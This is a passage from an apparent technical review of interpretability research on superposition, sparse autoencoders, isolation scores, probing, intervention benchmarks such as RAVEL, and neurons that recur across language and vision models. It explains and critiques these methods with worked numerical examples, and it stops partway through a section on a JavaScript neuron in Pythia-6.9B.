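Nelson and colleagues also prove that knowing the dictionary may not be enough to determine which entries an input activates. For some dictionaries, any accurate sparse encoder has an equally accurate alternative that activates different entries on some inputs. For example, suppose a dictionary has entries for dice, for poetry and for their sum. A passage with equal amounts of both could activate the first two entries or only the third.

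Their definition of "identifiable" requires agreement between training runs, but two runs can agree on the wrong features. They argue that nobody can test for the true features without already having them, but that agreement is a minimum requirement. Experiments on the stability of sparse autoencoders can therefore refute a claim to have found the network's features but can't establish one.

Even when features are independent and sparse, the best solution to a sparse autoencoder's training objective may be wrong. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Shi and colleagues analyze a model in which each feature is zero with a fixed probability and a matrix mixes the features. They report that the objective's best solutions recover the true features only under strict sparsity conditions.

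### Why a network would be linear in the first place

All of these theorems start from a linear model. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) combine sparse coding with a possible explanation for that linearity. In their model, hidden variables, such as whether a scene contains an elephant, generate the data through a nonlinear process, and a network turns the data into activations through a second nonlinear process. The combined map from hidden variables to activations is linear if it is invertible, the training task depends on all the variables, and training reaches the best solution.

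This result determines the hidden variables only up to an invertible linear map. Q has exactly this freedom, and Klindt and colleagues rely on sparse coding to remove it.

They illustrate linearity with an image model. Adding its activations for a picture of an elephant to those for a picture of a pink ball gives approximately its activations for a picture of both. Over ten examples, the activations matched significantly better than a baseline, but the raw pixels did not.

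The invertibility condition is hard to reconcile with superposition. A linear map from many features to fewer neurons can't be invertible for arbitrary feature values, so the condition can hold only if the possible inputs are restricted, for instance to sparse combinations. Klindt and colleagues also concede that assuming true variables lie behind the data is controversial.

Because those variables are unknown, they propose to judge the result by how interpretable it is. They cite a 2015 experiment by Faruqui and colleagues in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a group. Accuracy was 57 percent when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71 percent when they came from sparse codes. People do seem to understand sparse coordinates better, but the experiment doesn't test whether the network has the same coordinates.

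The table weighs the main conditions for the activations of language models.

| Condition | Theory | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Activations are sums of fixed directions | Both | Approximately true for many properties, with known exceptions |
| Features are not Gaussian | Independent components | Plausible, since many features are usually absent |
| Features are independent | Independent components | False for many named properties |
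| Few features are active at once | Sparse coding | Plausible, but nobody knows how many |
| Any two features rarely co-occur | Sparse coding | Doubtful for common or related features |
| Directions are nearly perpendicular | Sparse coding | Plausible for unrelated features, doubtful for related ones |
| The features explain nearly everything | Sparse coding | Current sparse autoencoders fall short |

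The sceptic is right that activations alone do not determine the features, but reasonable assumptions could make them do so. These assumptions are partly false in practice, and the theorems offer little guidance on how wrong the loadings can be as a result.

### Features that are not single directions

A deeper objection is that some features may not have a single direction. In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles. Shi and colleagues point out that these findings don't show how common such features are.

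A circle of months has at least two descriptions. One has twelve features, each present or absent, with directions spaced 30 degrees apart in a plane. The other has a single two-dimensional feature whose value is a point on the circle. If every input contains exactly one month, the two descriptions give identical activations. But by the definition of capacity, the months are heavily superposed in the first description, where each feature has only 1/6 of a dimension, and perfectly isolated in the second, where the single feature has both dimensions.

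The circle alone is not enough to make the choice, because the months also formed a circle in Prieto and colleagues' autoencoders, which had a separate input feature for each month.

Inputs that mention several months could help distinguish separate month features from a single circular one. If June and December are separate features with opposite directions, mentioning both should produce activations that nearly cancel. A network that computed four months after October by rotating the circle of months would be using the circle as a single feature.

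Independent component analysis can't choose axes within the plane either. The two coordinates of a point on a circle are not independent, since their squares always add up to the same number. If the months are evenly spread, no pair of axes is clearly better than another.

An isolation measure for such a feature must therefore give the same result for every choice of axes. The isolation score doesn't qualify, because a linear readout of one neuron can recover at most one of the two dimensions. A suitable measure follows from the definition of recovery R². Let feature r have several coordinates, uncorrelated with each other and with all other features, each with unit variance. Let W_r be the matrix of their loadings, with one column per coordinate, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The matrix

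M_r = W_rᵀ Σ⁻¹ W_r

then describes what the best linear decoder recovers. For a feature with one coordinate, M_r is simply its R². For more, the eigenvalues of M_r are the R² values along a set of perpendicular axes within the feature. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change them.

Suppose the circle of months occupies two neurons, each with unit variance from the months and a noise variance of 0.1. Both eigenvalues are 1/1.1 = 0.91, so the decoder recovers 1.82 of the two dimensions. Adding an unrelated feature with a loading of 1 on the first neuron changes the eigenvalues to 0.48 and 0.91. If the first neuron distinguishes January from July and the second distinguishes April from October, only the first distinction becomes less clear. The sum of the eigenvalues, 1.39, does not show that the loss affects only one distinction, so one should also report the smallest eigenvalue.

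This measure still requires someone to decide which coordinates belong to the same feature. It is also linear, so it can underestimate what a nonlinear decoder could recover. The mutual information between the feature and the activations would avoid that limitation. It would also stay the same under any invertible relabelling of the feature's values, but estimating it requires much more than covariances.

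### Recovering, identifying and using a feature

Recovering a feature's value is different from identifying its direction. In the original dice and poetry example, the readout (0.4, −0.2) recovers dice perfectly, but it is 45 degrees away from the dice direction, (3, 1). A researcher who mistook the readout for the feature direction would calculate the wrong capacity. Conversely, if sparse, positive features lie along three directions 120 degrees apart, skewness can identify all three directions, but no decoder can distinguish three equally active features from none.

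Neither result shows that the network uses the feature. Shi and colleagues cite a proof by Hänni and colleagues that a linear probe can read every pairwise combination of present-or-absent features from some one-layer networks with random weights. A probe could therefore detect "dice and poetry both present" in a network even if nothing in training favored computing it.

A similar gap affects tests of sparse autoencoders. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) notes that researchers usually count a known direction as recovered if some dictionary entry is close enough to it in angle, ignoring sign. It finds that a recovered feature can still be causally inert, and traces one form of this to antipodal pairs combined with encoders that pass only positive values. An entry pointing exactly opposite to dice would count as a perfect match for dice, but when dice is the only active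 feature, such an encoder leaves that entry at zero, so deleting the entry has no effect.

To show that the network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and observe what the network does. But this alone doesn't remove the ambiguity in Q. The rest of the network receives only h, so it responds to a change in h the same way whether we describe that change as an increase in the dice feature or as a mixture of two rotated features. An experiment can show that moving h along one direction affects only answers about dice, while moving it along another affects answers on several topics. That is a good reason to prefer the first direction, provided we require features to have selective effects.

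Some assumptions about the computation do determine directions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 theorem by Liu about functions that are sums of terms, each depending on the input along only one direction. Under certain conditions, someone who can choose the inputs and observe noisy outputs can recover these directions, even if they outnumber the input dimensions. An MLP with one hidden layer has this form, with one term per neuron. But its directions are the neurons' incoming weights, which anyone with access to the network already knows, and a feature spread over several neurons would not be among them.

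## Can isolation be measured for features named in advance?

If a researcher chooses a feature in advance, they don't have to discover it, so the ambiguity in Q disappears for that feature. For example, a researcher who labels every passage for how much it discusses dice knows the feature's value z_r on every input and can record the activations. The only unknown is how closely z_r and the activations are related.

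### From a correlation to a score

Under the assumptions behind the isolation score, the squared correlation between feature r and the readout of neuron j is s_jr/(1 + s_jr). Calling this squared correlation ρ² and solving for the score gives

s_jr = ρ² / (1 − ρ²).

A squared correlation of 0.5 gives a score of 1, and 0.9 gives 9. The isolation score s_r is the highest score of any neuron in the layer.

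Unlike the original definition, this estimator needs no list of other features and no choice of noise floor, because everything in the neuron's activation that doesn't vary with the label counts against the feature. It also doesn't depend on the units of the activation. However, the noise can differ from neuron to neuron, so Dravid and colleagues' limit on the sum of all scores doesn't apply to these scores.

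The highest of many correlations is biased upward in small samples. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons that are unrelated to dice and to each other. With 100 labelled passages, the best squared correlation would typically be about 0.15 by chance. Choosing the neuron on one half of the passages and calculating ρ² on the other half removes this bias. Very high scores are also sensitive to small changes in ρ². An increase from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the score from 9 to 19.

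### Labels that miss the network's own variable

The label has to match the variable in the network in meaning and in scale. If the squared correlation between the label and the network's variable is 0.8, and the label's errors are unrelated to the neuron, then the measured ρ² is 0.8 times the true ρ². A neuron with a true ρ² of 0.9 appears to have 0.72, and its score falls from 9 to 2.6. Even a neuron that matches the network's variable perfectly would score only 4.

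A label on a different scale from the neuron can distort the measurement more than labeling mistakes do, even if the label is entirely accurate. For a neuron that perfectly carries a bell-shaped variable, a label that records only whether the variable is above its median gives a ρ² of 0.64 and a score of 1.8. A label that marks only the top 1 percent of inputs gives a ρ² of 0.07.

Mismatches in meaning between a neuron and a label are harder to notice. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* gives the example of a label for politicians. If the other examples are names of people who aren't politicians, a neuron for all political content will score well. If they are random words, a neuron for people in general will score well too. The study also found a hockey neuron that looked more like a neuron for Canada, and neurons for programming languages that didn't activate on comments. A low score may mean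 only that the network's version of a concept covers different cases than the label does.

### Correlated features

The estimator also requires that the feature be uncorrelated with the others. Suppose dice and cards are correlated at 0.8, and a neuron without noise has a loading of 1 on each. Its activation is z_1 + z_2. The covariance with dice is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, and the variance is 1 + 1 + 2(0.8) = 3.6, so

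ρ² = 1.8² / 3.6 = 0.9.

The same is true for cards. The estimator gives both features a score of 9. But the definition leaves out covariances and compares one squared loading of 1 with another, so it gives a score of 1 and predicts a ρ² of only 0.5.

The score would also be misleading for a neuron that carries only cards. The neuron's squared correlation with dice is 0.8² = 0.64, so dice gets a score of 1.8 even though its loading is zero. In both examples, a score above 1 fails to guarantee that a feature has a neuron to itself.

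The figure of 0.9 still correctly measures how well the neuron predicts dice on ordinary text. As with "Christmas" and "December", the prediction will get worse on text where the two features don't occur together.

One remedy is to balance the data, for example by collecting equal numbers of passages that mention both dice and cards, only dice, only cards, and neither. The correlation is then zero, and the estimator gives the correct score of 1. But balancing also changes how common each feature is, which changes the score. Suppose dice appears in 1 percent of passages and adds 1 to a neuron's activation, while everything else contributes a variance of 0.1. On natural text, the variance from dice is 0.0099 and the score is about 0.1, so the neuron would be reported as dominated by other things. If half of the passages mention dice, the variance from dice is 0.25 and the score is 2.5, so the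 same neuron would be reported as dedicated to dice.

Some features can't be balanced at all. A city's country determines its continent, so no honest dataset contains a French city in Asia.

The usual statistical remedy is partial correlation, which removes from both the neuron and the feature whatever a third variable can predict. Here, controlling for cards removes the interference that the score is meant to count. Only dice is left in the neuron, so the partial correlation is 1 and the score is infinite.

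Regressing the neuron's activation on both labels works better. It recovers the two loadings of 1, and inserting them into the definition gives a score of 1. But the correlation makes the estimates less precise. At a correlation of 0.8, each estimated loading has 2.8 times the sampling variance it would have if the features were uncorrelated. Even to measure dice alone, the regression also needs a label for every feature correlated with dice. If board games has no label, the estimated loadings for dice and cards will include part of its contribution.

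### How many neurons a probe needs

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), the largest early study of named features in language models, used classifiers instead of correlations. Researchers labelled more than 100 features in text and ran the text through seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can use at most k neurons of an MLP layer. If one neuron is enough to detect a feature, the neuron may represent only that feature.

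The researchers measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases that the probe detects). In the best layer, a single well-chosen neuron had an average F1 of 0.83, and eight neurons reached about 0.9. A single random neuron reached 0.57, and eight reached 0.76. Much of the information about a typical label is therefore spread so widely that almost any handful of neurons contains some of it.

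The averages hide large differences between kinds of features.

| Kind of feature | Neurons needed | Location or trend |
|---|---|---|
| Human or programming language of a text | Often one | Mostly middle layers |
| Compound words, such as "social security" | One on a narrow test, several on general text | Early layers |
| Facts about people, such as gender | One in large enough models | Fewer needed as models grew |
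| Whether a factual statement is false | About 1,000 for 90 percent accuracy | No small group found |

The clearest evidence of superposition came from compound words. Many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished a phrase from others that shared one of its words, such as "social security" from "social media". But on a much larger collection of text, the same neurons also responded to many different unrelated phrases. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because the unrelated phrases that activated one neuron mostly didn't activate the other two.

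This arrangement suits compound words because only one can end at a given position in the text, so two phrases that share neurons are never present at the same time. The researchers also found that neurons in the first quarter of the layers tended to have large incoming weights and strongly negative biases. Their simplified model of superposition predicted this pattern, though they note that something else could cause it.

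However, a probe may need several neurons even when no feature is in superposition. A probe for athletes might combine one neuron that responds only to baseball players with another that responds only to basketball players. We can detect this case by checking whether the neurons are active on different people. The check fails for a label such as "living female soccer player", which a network could represent with three neurons that each respond to only one feature (living, female or soccer player) and are all active together.

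High accuracy doesn't prove isolation either, because accuracy depends on what else is in the test data. Suppose one example in five contains the feature, as in the compound-word data, and a neuron has a precision and a recall of 0.83. If we treat the neuron as on or off, its squared correlation with the label is 0.62, and its score is 1.6. Now suppose the feature occurs once in 1,000 words, while the neuron's rates of correct and false detection stay the same. Only 2 percent of its detections are then correct, and its score falls to 0.015. This problem arose with a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on paper titles, and the rest were on section titles.

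The context neurons come closest to complete isolation. One neuron in the 1-billion-parameter model responded to the word "return" in Go code, but not in other programming languages. The researchers declined to claim that any neuron is monosemantic, since a neuron for French could also respond to a feature too rare to appear in their samples. A neuron can have a high isolation score without being monosemantic, because rare features add little variance. It can respond to a great many of them and still score high for French.

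### Controlled images

Synthetic data reduce the problem of correlated labels, because the researcher decides which features appear together. Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and Kulkarni (*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?*, 2025) generated 500 simple images with one to five objects each, choosing at random from five shapes, six colors and five positions. They showed these images to the vision half of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For each of 24,576 neurons, they took the 30 images that activated it most and counted how often each of the 16 features appeared. They calculated the entropy of these counts, which is low when a few features dominate.

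Several of the most selective neurons favored more than one feature. One responded to circles, squares and the color pink. The entropies are hard to compare with an ideal because every object has a shape, a color and a position. Even with one object per image, a perfect detector of red would have an entropy of 2.17, compared with 2.77 for a neuron with no preference. These neurons are also coordinates of the MLP's output, which has no privileged basis, so mixed responses are expected even without superposition.

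Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then asked whether features that share neurons are harder to tell apart in CLIP's final output, and found a weak correlation. Their measure of sharing can't support that conclusion, because it simply adds up the two features' shares of the counts over the 1,000 most selective neurons. If half of the neurons respond only to red and half only to squares, the total is the same as if every neuron responded equally to both. The measure therefore shows only how much these neurons favor the two features overall.

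### Tokens as features

Language models have one ready-made list of named items, their vocabulary of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To predict the next token, a model multiplies its last activation vector by a matrix that has one row per token. The dot product with each row determines how likely that token is. Someone who treats tokens as features can therefore read each feature's direction from the weights.

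*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* did this with four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. It scaled every row to length 1 and calculated the dot products between all pairs of rows. The average squared dot product was roughly 1/N, where N is the width of the model. For 50,000 tokens in 768 dimensions, a typical token's capacity is then about 1/66 of a dimension.

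The researchers argue that if these overlaps are small, the part of the prediction loss that comes from limited width should be proportional to the average squared overlap, and so to 1/N. They fitted the measured losses with a constant plus a term that falls as a power of N, and found an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because wider models are usually also deeper, and the researchers acknowledge that depth may contribute to the trend.

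The average overlap is not a very informative measure of isolation, because it matches the value for random directions and is too coarse to detect meaningful exceptions. Suppose each of 50,000 tokens had a cosine of 0.7 with ten close relatives, such as its plural and its capitalized form. This would raise the average squared overlap only from 0.0013 to 0.0014.

Calling a token a feature also involves several assumptions, and the researchers themselves describe the identification as naive:

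- The rows are readouts, whereas capacity is defined for feature directions. The construction by Garg and colleagues shows that the two can be very different.
- Tokens need not be the network's own units. "Social security" is two tokens with one meaning, while the language of a text has no token. The researchers suggest that the size of the vocabulary may be only a lower bound on the number of independent things in language.
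- Only one token can come next, so two tokens never interfere by being present together. Capacity treats them as if they could.
- Some overlap is useful. Both "cats" and "dogs" can follow "I like", and a model that has to give both a high probability benefits from placing their rows close together.

We can't tell from the overlaps alone whether the rows for "cats" and "dogs" are similar because the network had too few dimensions to separate them or because the two words are interchangeable in many sentences.

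### Changing one attribute and checking the others

All the measurements so far concern what activations or weights contain, not whether the network uses a feature separately from the others. Shi and colleagues' scale for grading claims about features places a successful probe near the bottom and requires an intervention for the strongest claims.

The simplest intervention is to switch a neuron off. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* set its French neuron to zero and measured the change in the model's text-prediction loss. In the smallest model, the loss on French text rose by 8 percent, while other languages were nearly unaffected. In the largest, the loss on French text rose by 0.2 percent. Switching off single neurons that predicted facts about people, such as their occupation, had very little effect on the model's answers. The network may have calculated the fact earlier, or other neurons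 may carry the same information. A neuron can therefore correlate strongly with a feature but matter little to the output, and a small effect from switching it off doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the feature.

A feature can also be easy to read from a neuron but hard to change there without side effects. In the original example, with w_1 = (3, 1) for dice and w_2 = (1, 2) for poetry, dice has an isolation score of 8.2 in the first neuron. If we increase that neuron's activation by 3 and leave the second alone, later layers that separate the two features perfectly will receive 1.2 more units of dice but also 0.6 fewer units of poetry. To change only dice, we have to change both neurons' activations in the ratio 3 to 1.

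*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for such side effects. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes, such as a city's country, continent, language and time zone. The researchers run the language model Llama2-7B on a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace part of its activation vector with the same part of the vector from a text about Tokyo. If that part carries the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. They then make the same replacement while the model completes "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French.

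This procedure yields two numbers, Cause and Iso. Cause is the fraction of cases in which the target attribute changes to the second city's value. Iso is the fraction in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over all the other attributes. The benchmark score is the mean of the two. The table gives the scores, in percent, for cities and other items not used in training and for new prompts.

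| What the researchers replaced | New items | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Selected principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder entries | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| A subspace found by a linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Coordinates trained on Cause and Iso | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| A subspace trained on Cause | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A subspace trained on Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

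The baseline for these scores is 50. If the model's original answers are correct, an intervention that changes nothing has an Iso of 100 percent and a Cause of at least 0, so it scores at least 50. Only a score above 50 means that the target attribute changed more often than the others were disturbed. The best method exceeds this baseline by about 20 percentage points for new items and 31 for new prompts, while the sparse autoencoder shows no isolation by this standard. Part of the autoencoder's low score may come from its reconstruction errors, which alter the activations even when the swap itself is harmless.

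The researchers trained the linear probe to find directions from which a classifier could read an attribute. Interventions that replaced those directions scored about 50, so being able to read an attribute from them didn't make it possible to change only that attribute. Methods trained on interventions did better. Subspaces also did better than sets of coordinates, which is unsurprising in the residual stream, where the coordinates have no special meaning. The best method's subspaces used about 4 percent of the dimensions, or roughly 160 of 4,096, so these attributes were far from single directions.

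Some attributes separated much better than others. When Huang and colleagues trained a subspace only to change the continent, replacing that subspace also changed the time zone in 62 percent of cases. Training on Iso as well removed most of this side effect, so the first subspace had included more than it needed. But no method could separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five methods trained on labels failed on these same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the network rather than from how any one method was trained.

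Such a failure may occur because the attributes overlap in the activations or because the network calculates one from the other. If Llama2-7B infers that people in a city speak Japanese because the city is in Japan, changing only the country should change the language too. This would count as a failure under Iso even if the country had its own perpendicular direction. Such an inference is plausible for country and language but not for latitude and longitude, since neither determines the other. Latitude and longitude are the least correlated of the pairs of city attributes that the researchers compare when describing the data, so nearly uncorrelated labels don't guarantee that one can change the attributes separately.

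Isolation also depends on the layer. For the country attribute, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where the overall score was highest. A researcher who measured only an early layer would have concluded that the model barely separates a city's country from its other attributes.

Huang and colleagues searched one layer at a time, at the last token of each name, and mostly for linear subspaces. An attribute they failed to isolate could still be separate in a combination of layers or tokens that they didn't test. A positive result can also mislead, because a subspace trained to change the model's answers might do so in a way the network never does on its own. Testing on new cities and prompts makes this less likely but can't rule it out. The experiments used only one model, from 2023, and the researchers advise repeating them before assuming the same methods would work best elsewhere.

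## Do neurons that recur across models show which features are isolated?

Measuring a feature chosen in advance requires labels, and nobody can label a feature they haven't thought of. *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid et al., 2023) introduced a method for vision models that avoids labels by comparing independently trained models. If two language models each have a neuron that responds almost only to dice, those two neurons should respond to the same passages, whether or not anyone knows that the feature is dice. Dravid and colleagues call such pairs Rosetta Neurons.

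### How the matching works

The researchers run the same text through both models and record the activation of every MLP neuron. The models may split the text into tokens differently, so the researchers keep only the token boundaries that both share and average each neuron's activation over each span between them. They then calculate the Pearson correlation across all spans for every pair of neurons, one from each model.

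Two neurons match only if they are mutual nearest neighbors, meaning that each has its highest correlation with the other. Suppose a dice neuron in the first model has a correlation of 0.8 with a neuron in the second, and that neuron has a correlation of 0.85 with another dice neuron in the first model. The procedure discards the pair at 0.8, so a neuron can be well isolated and still have no match. The rule also sets no minimum correlation, so a pair at 0.1 is a match if neither neuron is in a pair with a higher correlation.

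### From isolation to correlation

The correlation between two matched neurons depends on their isolation scores. Let the best neuron for feature r have score s in one model and s′ in the other. Dividing each activation by its loading on the feature gives z_r + ε in the first model and z_r + ε′ in the second, where the errors have variances 1/s and 1/s′. If the errors are uncorrelated with the feature and with each other, the covariance of the two readouts is the variance of z_r, which is 1. Their variances are 1 + 1/s and 1 + 1/s′, so the correlation is

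ρ = 1/√((1 + 1/s)(1 + 1/s′)).

Writing q = s/(1 + s) for the feature's share of the neuron's variance simplifies the formula to ρ = √(q q′). Two neurons with scores of 9 have a correlation of 0.90, and two with scores of 1 have a correlation of 0.50. If one score is 9 and the other is 1, the correlation is 0.67.

The result assumes that interference is independent across models. Dravid and colleagues argue that each model mixes its less important features in its own way. If the two mixtures are random directions in a space of L leftover features, the covariance between the errors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√(s s′ L), where s and s′ are the two scores. When both scores are 1 and L is 10,000, that size is 0.01, compared with a covariance of 1 from the shared feature.

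Small networks mix features differently from one training run to the next. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of toy autoencoders on the same 64 sparse features, starting from different random weights. They compared how the neurons in each pair combined the features that both models represented. For almost every neuron, the most similar combination in the other model had a correlation below 0.5 with its own.

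Large networks may be less independent of one another, because models trained on similar text can benefit from the same arrangements. For example, storing two compound words in the same neurons is advantageous when the words never occur together. Longon and colleagues warn that full-size networks could converge on similar arrangements of superposed features.

### How the number of matches grows

Dravid and colleagues matched language models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each pair of similarly sized models, they used about 10 million tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text. They also matched image generators with image-recognition models of up to 5 billion parameters, using 50,000 generated images.

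The number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with fitted exponents between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both language and vision models. With those exponents, a model with 50 times as many neurons has only 7 to 15 times as many matches, so the matched fraction falls. The trend also held when the researchers required a neuron to match in two other model families instead of one. Allowing each neuron several nearest neighbors increased the counts but left the exponents in a narrow range below 1.

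The fits have an R² of about 0.99, but they use few points. The Pythia and OPT curve has six pairs of models, and the Pythia and GPT-2 curve has three. A line has two adjustable parameters, so a close fit to three points is weak evidence for a power law. The vision curves also combine different families of image generators at different sizes, so size isn't the only thing that changes along them.

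The researchers ran two controls to test whether the matching procedure produces the trend by itself. They first matched untrained networks with random weights. They found few matches, and the number didn't grow consistently with network size, so a larger pool of candidate neurons doesn't explain the trend. They then shuffled the text positions for one of two trained models before calculating correlations, which keeps each neuron's distribution of activations but breaks the link to the input. Only about 20 to 100 matches remained, again without a trend.

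The shuffled control has surprisingly few matches. If all the correlations between two sets of n neurons were independent random draws, any given pair would have the highest value in both its row and its column with probability 1/(2n − 1), so about n/2 pairs would match by chance. The much lower count suggests that a few neurons with extreme activations are the nearest neighbors of most of the others. It also means that the shuffled count may not show how many weak matches occur on aligned text.

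Both controls support the conclusion that matched neurons respond similarly to the input. They don't test whether that response comes from one feature, because neurons in two trained models that had learned to respond to the same mixture of dice and poetry would pass both controls.

DINOv3, a family of vision models, is an exception to the trend. Its number of matches does not rise steadily with size, though its predecessor DINOv2's does. Dravid and colleagues suggest this is because an extra training constraint pushes DINOv3's intermediate activations toward statistics from earlier in training. If so, the number of matches depends on how a network is trained as well as on its size.

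### What the exponents and the simulation test

The model behind the isolation score predicts an exponent of 1/β, so the fitted exponents correspond to a β of about 1.4 to 2. Confirming the model requires an independent measurement of β. Researchers could switch off matched neurons one at a time, rank them by how much the loss rises, and check how fast the effect falls with rank. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that switching off neurons that recur across five GPT-2 models significantly raised the loss. But the effect of switching off one neuron also depends on whether other neurons carry the same information, so this method would measure a feature's importance only roughly.

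Dravid and colleagues also tested their procedure on pairs of synthetic networks. They chose loadings that would produce the scores their theory predicts. Both networks in a pair received the same random feature values, but each had its own background mixtures and noise. For layers of 1,024 to 131,072 neurons and six values of β between 1.5 and 3, the number of matches grew as a power of the number of neurons, with exponents close to 1/β.

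The simulation shows that mutual nearest neighbors can find isolated features when such features exist and interference is independent. It provides no evidence that trained networks have the predicted scores, because the researchers built those scores into the synthetic networks. Agreement on the exponents is also a fairly easy test to pass. Only features with a positive score received their own neuron, and the number of those features already grows as N^(1/β), so any rule that matched a fixed fraction of them would give the same exponent.

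### Universal neurons in GPT-2

An earlier study, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024), used a minimum correlation and found very few recurring neurons. It compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, using 100 million tokens. For each neuron, it found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. It then repeated the search after replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. It counted a neuron as universal if its average best correlation with the original neurons exceeded its average with the mixtures by more than 0.5.

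This baseline is stricter than untrained networks or shuffled text because it preserves everything in the trained layer except the neuron axes. Under the formula above, if the scores are equal, a correlation over 0.5 also implies a score over 1. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3 percent.

The study doesn't clearly support the later scaling law. In GPT2-small, 4.16 percent of neurons were universal, or about 1,530 of 36,864. The number fell slightly from GPT2-small to GPT2-medium, whereas the fitted exponents predict an increase by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT2-small, but only about 460 are universal. Gurnee and colleagues treat GPT2-small as an outlier and leave the effect of scale open. The two studies also count different things, since a pair of neurons with a low correlation can be a Rosetta match but not universal.

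The activations of universal neurons are more direct evidence about isolation. Compared with other neurons in the same layer, universal neurons had very high skewness and kurtosis, meaning they were usually inactive but occasionally responded strongly. The other neurons typically had skewness near 0 and kurtosis near 3, as a Gaussian variable does. Mixing many independent features makes activations look Gaussian, so we would expect this difference if universal neurons mixed fewer features. However, a neuron that responds to two rare features, such as dice and poetry, could also have high kurtosis.

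Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests for labels such as "this token is in capitals". For each neuron and label, they calculated the fraction of the neuron's variance that the label explains. For a yes-or-no label, this equals the squared correlation between the neuron and the label, from which one can calculate an isolation score. One could apply these tests to matched neurons to check directly how isolated their features are.

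Many universal neurons also had near duplicates within the same model. Gurnee and colleagues mention 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. One possible explanation they offer is that such neurons share a common feature but differ in the rare features they also represent. Few of the neurons had nearly identical weights, which fits that explanation but also fits the idea that the model averages several noisy copies of a feature. If the first explanation is right, neurons can be highly correlated and still quite polysemantic, because rare features add little variance.

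Duplicate neurons also complicate the search for mutual nearest neighbors. If each model has several dice neurons, some may have no match and count as non-Rosetta neurons, even though they isolate the feature just as well. A missing match is therefore weak evidence that a neuron mixes features.

### Are matched neurons more selective?

The allocation model predicts that the average isolation of matched neurons rises with network size while unmatched neurons stay mixed. Dravid and colleagues couldn't observe the isolation score, so they tested this prediction with two substitutes.

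The language-model experiments used a measure from Gurnee and colleagues. It is the excess kurtosis of the cosines between the weights through which a neuron affects later layers and each token's row in the model's output matrix. This kurtosis is high if the neuron is strongly aligned with a few tokens and weakly aligned with the rest. Its average rose with model size among the Rosetta Neurons of Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5, and stayed near zero among other neurons.

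This measure describes what a neuron promotes or suppresses, while the isolation score describes what activates it. A neuron that responds to both dice and poetry but promotes only the word "roll" would have high kurtosis. A perfect detector of French might have low kurtosis, because it slightly promotes thousands of French tokens.

Kurtosis also depends on the model's width. Suppose a neuron's output weights have a cosine of 0.3 with 10 of 50,000 tokens, while the other cosines resemble those of random directions. In a model with 768 dimensions, the excess kurtosis is about 0.85. With 4,096 dimensions, it is about 23, because random cosines are smaller and the same 10 tokens stand out more. Random directions have excess kurtosis near zero at either width. The measured pattern could be partly due to wider models, even if matched neurons were no more selective.

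For vision models, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to classify whether each neuron was monosemantic, meaning that it responds to a single visual feature. They gave it the 20 images that most activated the neuron, with maps of where in each image the neuron activated. At each model size, they tested five groups of 100 Rosetta Neurons and five of 100 other neurons. The fraction labeled monosemantic rose with vision model size among Rosetta Neurons and fell among the others. Showing more images lowered both fractions but left the gap about the same.

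A prediction task tested the judge's reliability. After seeing a neuron's top 20 images, GPT-5.4 had to pick out the next 5 from a set that also contained 5 weakly activating images. It classified 79 percent of the images correctly, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The judge can therefore often recognize what activates a neuron, but its verdicts on monosemanticity could still be wrong, because a neuron for cats and cars could be just as predictable as one for cats alone.

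A neuron can also look much cleaner from its top images alone than from its isolation score. Suppose dice appear in one image in 1,000 and raise a neuron's activation by 10, while everything else contributes bell-shaped variation with a variance of 1. Among 50,000 images, the top 20 will all show dice. But dice contribute a variance of only 0.1, so the isolation score is 0.1.

Even taken at face value, the rising fraction would not be explained by the allocation model. It suggests that the typical matched neuron becomes cleaner, but in the model only the mean score rises and the median stays the same.

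Dravid and colleagues also found that as Pythia and Qwen2.5 models got larger, the passages that most activated Rosetta Neurons came increasingly from code and mathematics, relative to how common those categories are in the Pile. Other neurons showed no such shift. This tests whether larger models share neurons for more specialized features, as the theory suggests, but it doesn't measure how isolated those features are.

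### One neuron for JavaScript

The most direct test of isolation used a single neuron in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers chose it because the passages in the Pile that activated it most were JavaScript, then ran it on CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages. They ranked the functions by the neuron's average activation and kept the highest-ranked ones until they had as many tokens as the collection's JavaScript portion, about 6 percent of the total.

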